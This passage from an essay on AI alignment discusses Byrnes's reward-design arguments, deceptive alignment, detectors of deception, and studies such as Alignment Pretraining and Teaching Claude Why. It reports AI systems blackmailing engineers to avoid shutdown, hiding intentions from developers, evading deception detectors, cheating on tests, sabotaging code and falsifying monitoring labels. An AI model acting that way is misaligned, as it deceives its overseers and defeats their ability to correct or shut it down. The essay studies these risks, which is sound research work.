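These examples assume an agent that pursues its reward to the limit and is strong enough to get away with it. With a weaker agent, the user notices the paint shaker, takes back the tracker and complains, and the designers improve the reward. Byrnes accepts this, and says such agents are usually developed in a loop. People train an agent, see what it does, switch it off if they don't like the result, change the reward or the training, and try again. He thinks this works well now and will keep working for some time.

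Byrnes argues that the loop of finding and fixing errors fails once an agent plans well enough to treat the loop itself as an obstacle. Just as someone who expects the cafeteria to be closed packs a lunch, an agent that expects its programmers to stop it will make a plan that survives their attempt, perhaps by hiding its intentions while it gathers resources and copies itself elsewhere. He expects a fairly sharp change from a product that keeps improving to a threat that nobody can switch off. Earlier warning signs might not help, because developers would use the same loop to remove them and then think they had solved the problem.

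This applies the argument for deceptive alignment to the developers' routine, and it also assumes that the agent has a goal it wants to protect. An agent that treats a person's attempt to switch it off as useful information, as in an assistance game, would have no reason to plan around it. Rewards that cover only the next hour would also weaken the motive to do so. Byrnes agrees that this might reduce the danger, but points out that it would give up the long-term planning that makes Silver and Sutton's agents attractive.

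People who favour gradual correction reply that an agent will not go from harmless to unstoppable in one step. They expect models that are bad at hiding their faults to come first, so developers can study each kind of failure while it does little harm. For example, developers noticed cheating on software tests in models that could do little damage with it. In a comment on Byrnes's essay, a reader suggested that developers may have to solve reward hacking anyway before they can build extremely capable systems. Byrnes replied that he expected developers to keep finding and correcting faults in models like o3, because they can penalise flagrant lying as easily as a wrong answer in mathematics. He predicted failure for later agents that rely much more on reinforcement learning.

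Experiments on Atari games suggest that continual correction helps. Leike and colleagues report that when researchers stopped updating a reward model and trained an agent against it, the agent learned to exploit it, so its predicted score rose while its real score collapsed. When people gave feedback during training, they could spot and correct such exploits. Marklund and colleagues likewise propose that continuing to learn people's preferences might reduce risk without limiting capability. Both approaches depend on the agent not tampering with the feedback.

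Developers can learn about later agents from early failures only if the later agents fail in similar ways and just as visibly. Suppose an agent with a bad goal reveals it in one test in ten. The chance that 50 independent tests all miss it is about 0.5 per cent. If a more capable successor reveals the goal in only one test in a thousand, that chance rises to about 95 per cent. Developers would see the failure rate fall after each correction, but could not tell from that alone whether the agents were becoming safer or only better at passing tests.

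The other hope is that models will help to oversee their successors. Each would then judge an agent only slightly more capable than itself, and could read far more of that agent's work than any person could. But this depends on the earliest models being sound. If an early model has a bad goal, it may approve a successor with the same goal, and models that learned from similar data may miss the same errors. Meanwhile, the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

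One of the two kinds of experiment that would do most to settle the matter would measure how accurately people judge models trained to satisfy them. Researchers would choose tasks whose answers a program can check, hide that program from the judges, and keep it out of training. They would then train models of increasing strength to satisfy judges aided by assistants or debates. Training should continue until the judges' scores stop rising, since a method that works on ordinary arguments may fail on arguments a model has learned to use because they win. If true accuracy, as measured by the program, held up as the gap between judge and model widened, the case for a learned reward would be much stronger. If it fell, researchers would learn how large a gap each method can tolerate.

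The other experiment would test the usual loop of training, inspecting and adjusting a model. One team would give a model an unintended goal, along with accurate information about how developers inspect and retrain models. A second team, which did not know the goal, would run the loop, and the first team would then check whether the goal was gone or only harder to detect. Researchers would repeat this with each new generation of models. A sudden rise in hidden goals would support Byrnes. A run of successes would be harder to interpret, because he too expects the loop to work until agents can plan around it. Both sides would therefore need to agree beforehand on the level of planning ability at which the loop should start to fail.

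## Can values be instilled by more than scoring behaviour?

An agent that wants what its designers intend can behave identically to one that is waiting for a chance to do something else, and accurate scoring then rewards both equally. Some researchers who accept that training shapes an agent's values therefore want to do more than score its behaviour. Steven Byrnes proposes rewards that depend partly on what the agent is thinking. Researchers at several organisations instead work on the text that a language model learns from, hoping to give it good dispositions that later rewards will not remove.

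### Rewards that depend on thoughts

Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on an agent's visible actions and the state of the world. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), he writes that almost every reward function in the research literature is behaviorist. One exception is a reward for curiosity, which depends on what is new to the agent. He argues that behaviorist rewards will eventually produce agents that scheme, because a penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for getting caught lying.

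Suppose the cleaning robot sometimes breaks a lamp, and hiding the pieces instead of reporting them saves it time worth 0.1 in reward. The staff find one hidden lamp in twenty, and they deduct 1 from the robot's reward each time. Hiding a lamp therefore increases its reward by 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.05 on average, so training makes hiding more likely. If the designers triple the penalty, hiding reduces the reward by 0.05 on average. But hiding increases the reward again if the robot gets better at it and the staff find fewer than one lamp in thirty. Byrnes expects an agent to learn from many such small successes that breaking rules unseen is generally good, and eventually to apply the lesson to something like copying itself onto the internet.

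He contrasts this agent with himself in a thought experiment. An all-powerful being called Omega offers him a series of secret bargains. On the first day, he can prevent 100,000 people from catching HIV by putting a speck of dust in the eye of an alien too far away ever to affect him. The bargains get worse, and by the tenth day he can get his spouse a small bubble tea by destroying a planet of billions of happy aliens. He would refuse, although nobody would ever find out. He explains that he would know about the aliens' suffering, and that the thought of it would trigger a negative reward in his brain, as real as the pain of a stubbed toe.

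Byrnes's hypothesis about how the brain does this has several steps:

1. Inborn circuits respond to faces, voices and human touch.
2. Their signals train a second system to recognise when other people are present and how they feel.
3. This second system also responds to thoughts about people, so believing that a distant friend is suffering feels bad.
4. The brain updates the second system only when the inborn circuits detect a real person.

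The last step keeps compassion from wearing off. Without it, someone who repeatedly gained by harming absent people would gradually learn that such harm is fine. Byrnes explains the third step with the example of a spider. If the brain penalised only the sight of a spider, a person could avoid the penalty by closing their eyes, so the brain must also penalise the belief that a spider is nearby.

He thinks pride works in a similar way. People feel a little of the pleasure of approval just by imagining how they would look to those they admire, and he would not be surprised if some do this 10,000 times a day. Wanting to impress a friend tomorrow gives someone a reason to plan and perhaps to deceive, but a person who is proud of behaving honestly gets the reward while doing so and has much less reason to scheme for it.

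This theory explains why people often behave well when no one is watching, which rewards for behaviour do not easily explain. But human kindness is limited evidence about a superintelligent agent, because people have roughly equal abilities and depend on one another. Those who gain great power over others have often treated them badly. People also learn to avoid thoughts that would make them feel guilty, such as thoughts about how the animals they eat were kept. Byrnes describes his account of the brain as a sketch that needs experiments. Neuroscientists also disagree about whether the brain uses reinforcement learning, partly because they define the term differently.

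### A field of reward function design

In December 2025 Byrnes called for more people to work on such questions, in *We need a field of Reward Function Design*. He observes that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning typically has a few paragraphs on what the reward should be, and the rest is about how to maximise it. Yet the reward function is a tiny piece of code with an enormous effect. If an engineer swaps the rewards for winning and losing at Reversi, a program like AlphaZero will become very good at losing. Byrnes sees a similar imbalance in the work of neuroscientists interested in AI, who study how the brain learns from rewards but neglect the hypothalamus and brainstem, which he thinks mainly determine what is rewarding.

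Byrnes wants to find a reward function that would make a powerful agent care about people's welfare for its own sake, or to learn that none exists. He does not claim to have found one. One reader suggested letting a computer search for it by simulating societies of agents. Byrnes replied that a search is useful only if some of the candidates are good, and that nobody yet knows how to write down a set that includes good ones. The simulations might also mislead, because an agent raised among simulated agents could feel compassion for other AIs and none for humans.

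A reward based on thoughts is also still a number computed by a program that makes mistakes, so the results on over-optimised scores apply to it too. An agent rewarded for believing that people are happy might arrange to believe it, or create beings that trigger its compassion more easily than people do. Byrnes calls this general problem over-sculpting, where training fits an agent's desires to the reward function so closely that the agent exploits the function's errors. Designers could stop updating the desires at some point, as he thinks the brain stops updating compassion when nobody is present. He expects that stopping all such updates after a set time would be too crude. Selective pauses might help, but the agent's values would then depend on the order of its experiences and on how it extended old concepts to new situations.

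A commenter on *Reward Function Design* argues that a number can be safe to maximise if the agent values each further gain much less than the last. The proposal is to make agents averse to risk and pay them for their work. In the standard form of this idea, an agent with wealth w has utility:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

Here α sets how strongly the agent dislikes risk. Its utility can never exceed 1, however much it owns. Suppose a rebellion would bring limitless wealth with probability p and nothing otherwise, so its expected utility is p. A guaranteed payment of −ln(1 − p)/α or more is at least as good for the agent. With α at 0.001 per dollar, $693 is enough to deter an agent with a 50 per cent chance of success, and $6,908 is enough if the chance is 99.9 per cent.

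These sums are small, but no payment is enough if success is certain, and a superintelligent agent might be close to certain. The commenter proposes giving the agent direct control of an automatic account, so that its payment is at least as secure as its chance of winning. The scheme also needs training to produce an agent with this attitude to risk. The commenter thinks this is easy because designers can check the formula exactly. But a correct formula does not ensure that the agent learns the intended attitude, since the CoinRun agents learned the wrong goal from a correct reward.

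Byrnes distinguishes rewards from motivations in reply to a related suggestion about goals that let people shut an agent down. People usually design a motivation by describing in words what the agent should want, whereas a reward function has to be executable code. As with Hibbard's model-based utility functions, someone must also specify which parts of the agent's model represent a human or an off switch.

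### Learning to disguise a thought

To reward a model's thoughts, developers need a way to read them. They could use the model's written reasoning, or a detector trained to recognise deception in the network's internal activity. Basing rewards on either might teach the model to disguise its thoughts instead of changing them.

Suppose an agent earns 1 for finishing a task and loses 2 if the detector finds deception. It can finish 70 per cent of tasks honestly and 95 per cent by deceiving people. If the detector catches every deception, honesty earns 0.7 on average and deception earns 0.95 − 2 = −1.05. But if the agent happens to find a way of representing the same plan that the detector catches only one time in ten, deception earns 0.95 − 0.2 = 0.75, so training favours the disguised version. The developers also can't rely on the detector as an independent check any more, because when it finds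 no deception, that no longer shows the agent is honest.

The argument shows that training can favour disguise, but not how easily a model will find one. If the detector responds to something the agent needs for any deceptive plan, such as a representation of what the victim will wrongly believe, evading the detector may be harder than being honest. Updating its detector only in the presence of real people may give the brain some protection. Designers could copy this by retraining their detector on cases where they know whether the agent is deceiving anyone, but such cases become harder to find as the agent gets better at deception.

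Researchers could measure the danger by training models against one detector while keeping a second, built by a different method, out of training. They would use tasks where a program can check whether the models lied. If lying fell along with both detectors' readings, the reward would be changing what the models do. If only the first detector's readings fell, the models would be learning to evade that detector. Repeating the experiment with more capable models would show whether they evade detection more easily.

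### Dispositions learned from text

A game-playing agent that starts from random settings has no attitude to people. All its preferences must come from its rewards, so training won't favour kindness unless kindness affects those rewards. A language model has already learned about human character by the time its reinforcement learning begins. To predict how a story continues after a nurse finds a patient's wallet, it must be able to represent what decent, careless and dishonest nurses would each do, and how likely each is. When developers ask it to continue as a helpful assistant, it draws on the characters in its training text that such an assistant would resemble.

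A model pre-trained on human writing can act kindly before anyone has rewarded it for kindness. One reply to Byrnes's call for a new field describes pre-training as supplying the potential behaviours from which reinforcement learning selects. These include cruelty, since people write about that too, and much of their writing about AI is about machines that turn on their makers.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether this writing affects how models behave. They call the mix of aligned and misaligned behaviour that a base model draws on when asked to play a given character its "alignment prior". They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens and varied only the text about AI. For two of the models, synthetic documents about AIs facing difficult choices made up about 1 per cent of the training text. Each model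 was asked, as an AI assistant, to choose between an aligned action and a misaligned one that would help it gain resources, avoid shutdown or pursue some other aim. The table shows how often it chose the misaligned action.

| Text about AI in training | Situations like those in the documents | Situations from a safety textbook |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever the web contained | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
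| Documents about misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked better than removing bad ones, and it also worked on the textbook situations, for which nobody had written documents. Most of the benefit remained when the researchers added the documents only in the last tenth of the base model's training. General ability fell by at most 4 percentage points.

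The difference also persisted after further training on example conversations and human preferences. When both models were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model trained on text about aligned AIs. Surprisingly, the model trained on text about misaligned AIs was also better aligned than the ordinary one after this further training. Tice and colleagues suggest that later training may correct bad behaviour more easily when the model already represents it clearly.

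These tests measure which of two written options a small model picks, so they are weak evidence about what an agent does over weeks of work. They do show that two models given identical later training can still differ because of the text they were trained on first.

### Teaching Claude why

Anthropic has tried similar methods on larger models. In a fictional test, its Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail after learning that an engineer was having an affair and was about to shut them down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces this mainly to gaps in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations. Given tools and a dramatic situation, the model seems to have treated the prompt as the start of a story and behaved as AIs in stories do. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the prompt gave the AI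 a name other than Claude.

The researchers gave each copy of Sonnet 4 different extra training. They then measured how often each copy misbehaved in three tests that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Amount of text (tokens) | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
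| The same kind of examples, with ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
| More examples with ethical reasoning | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

In the second and third rows, the AI in the examples always does the right thing, but only in the third does it usually explain why in ethical terms. To get these explanations, the researchers instructed the model that wrote the examples to think about honesty and human oversight, then removed the instruction before training. The two sets had very different effects, even though the conduct in them was equally good. When the researchers instead selected examples using the preference model that served as their reward, the result was worse than 15 per cent. They think this model was bad at evaluating such situations.

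The last row is the most striking because the user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. Training on this advice matched the best result from training on cases like the test, with about one twenty-eighth as much text. It also improved behaviour on a separate automated audit, whereas training on cases like the test did not. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on cases like the test, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did. Such training can therefore hide a problem from evaluators.

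Most of the effect of the advice came from the quality of the answers. Claude drafted each answer, then rewrote it while referring to the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Misbehaviour was 19 per cent without the rewriting and 1 per cent with it.

In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving well. None of this text was about blackmail, but the best mixture reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. Many stories narrated a character's thoughts while it set boundaries or stayed calm in a difficult conversation. The researchers are unsure whether these details matter or whether any stories about kind AIs would be enough.

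This is good evidence that explanations generalise better than bare examples of conduct, at least from these conversations to these tests. It doesn't support Byrnes's thought-based rewards, because the reasoning in the examples was text addressed to a reader, and nobody trained the model on measurements of its internal activity. A model could learn to give admirable reasons without acting on them in every situation. The researchers found one sign of such a gap when models trained on the documents gave different answers about what Claude believes and what they themselves believe.

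### Why Anthropic remains worried

Seven months later, Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) gave a less hopeful assessment for the Anthropic team that studies models' internal workings. Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also wrote that Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up prohibited actions.

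Lindsey's assessment is compatible with the earlier results. Kutasov and colleagues showed that some methods transfer to new situations better than others, and their own first attempt transferred badly. But Anthropic had used the better methods on every production model from Opus 4.5 onwards, and serious misbehaviour continued. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes several incidents during security tests partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. In July 2026 Anthropic also published case studies in which models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified labels meant for monitoring other AIs. These cases show that near-perfect results on the blackmail test did not reliably predict behaviour elsewhere, though they don't show how much worse the models would have been without the new training.

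Evan Hubinger, also of Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that he considered most current language models pretty well aligned but was still very worried about later ones. One reason is that later models may get much more of their ability from reinforcement learning, which could change the dispositions they got from text.

### What heavy reinforcement learning might remove

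A disposition that doesn't reduce an agent's reward might last through any amount of training, while one that reduces it slightly could disappear. In a simple model, each training step multiplies the odds that an agent reports its failures honestly by e raised to the power of the reward for honesty minus the reward for concealment. If the agent starts out honest 99 per cent of the time, and honesty earns 0.01 less reward than concealment, it will be honest only half the time after about 460 steps.

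| Training steps | Chance of an honest report |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 100 | 97% |
| 500 | 40% |
| 1,000 | 0.4% |

If honesty did not reduce the reward, the chance would stay at 99 per cent. If honesty increased the reward slightly, the chance would rise. Real networks are more complicated because training on one task also affects behaviour on others. For example, models that learn to cheat on coding tasks can also begin to sabotage safety research. But Tice and colleagues cite work showing that language models resist later training and tend to return to behaviour they learned in pre-training.

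Kutasov and colleagues prepared versions of a smaller Claude model in different ways, then trained each with reinforcement learning to test whether the differences would last. Every version improved, and those trained on documents about the constitution kept their advantage. But the reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged. The researchers do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to hack rewards in training that encourages it. An August 2026 Anthropic study of AI systems that automate alignment research also did not test whether improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

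The most relevant evidence comes from OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026). The researchers made three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini. One was trained on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about aligned AIs, another on as many about misaligned AIs, and the third on neither. All three then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

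On questions like those in the documents, the versions still differed in the expected order, though by less than in the original study. In more realistic conversations, the two versions trained on the documents behaved about equally well on most tests, and at least as well as the third. The version trained on the aligned documents did better on the blackmail test, but the one trained on the misaligned documents did better on a test of concern for people's well-being. When the models worked as agents and could secretly break rules or cheat on impossible coding tasks, the three versions did not differ significantly on average.

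This counts against the idea that reading about good AIs is enough to protect a model through later training. It is less clear that reinforcement learning destroyed a good disposition, because the documents may never have affected realistic behaviour. Scores on nearly all the conversation tests also rose during reinforcement learning, whereas simply weakening a good disposition would have lowered them. OpenAI's researchers suggest that both sets of documents may have made alignment more prominent to the model or made it better at recognising tests. They used a modest amount of one kind of document, and did not try a constitution or advice on dilemmas.

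Reward-seeking also rose during o3's training, which is another warning. But that run included no safety training, so it does not show what would have happened to a model whose values had been taught well.

An experiment that combined these approaches could answer much of this question. Researchers would divide copies of one base model into three groups. The first would get the constitution, stories and advice that worked for Claude. The second would get an equal amount of neutral text about AI safety, to test whether familiarity with the subject alone explains the effect. The third would get no extra text. All the copies would then go through as much reinforcement learning for capability as developers use for their strongest models. Half of each group would train on tasks with carefully checked scoring, and half on tasks with known loopholes. At regular intervals, the researchers would test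 the copies as agents in long, unfamiliar tasks and check internal readings for signs that they recognised a test.

If the well-prepared copies kept their advantage in both halves, dispositions learned from text would seem a sound basis for later training. If they lost it only on the tasks with loopholes, developers would need to focus on making rewards more accurate. If they lost it even with accurate scoring, Byrnes's worry about agents that learn mostly from reward would apply to language models too. The rate of loss would matter as much as the final result, because Silver and Sutton want agents to learn from far more experience than today's models. An advantage of 30 percentage points that halved with every tenfold increase in reinforcement learning would be less than 4 points after a thousandfold increase.
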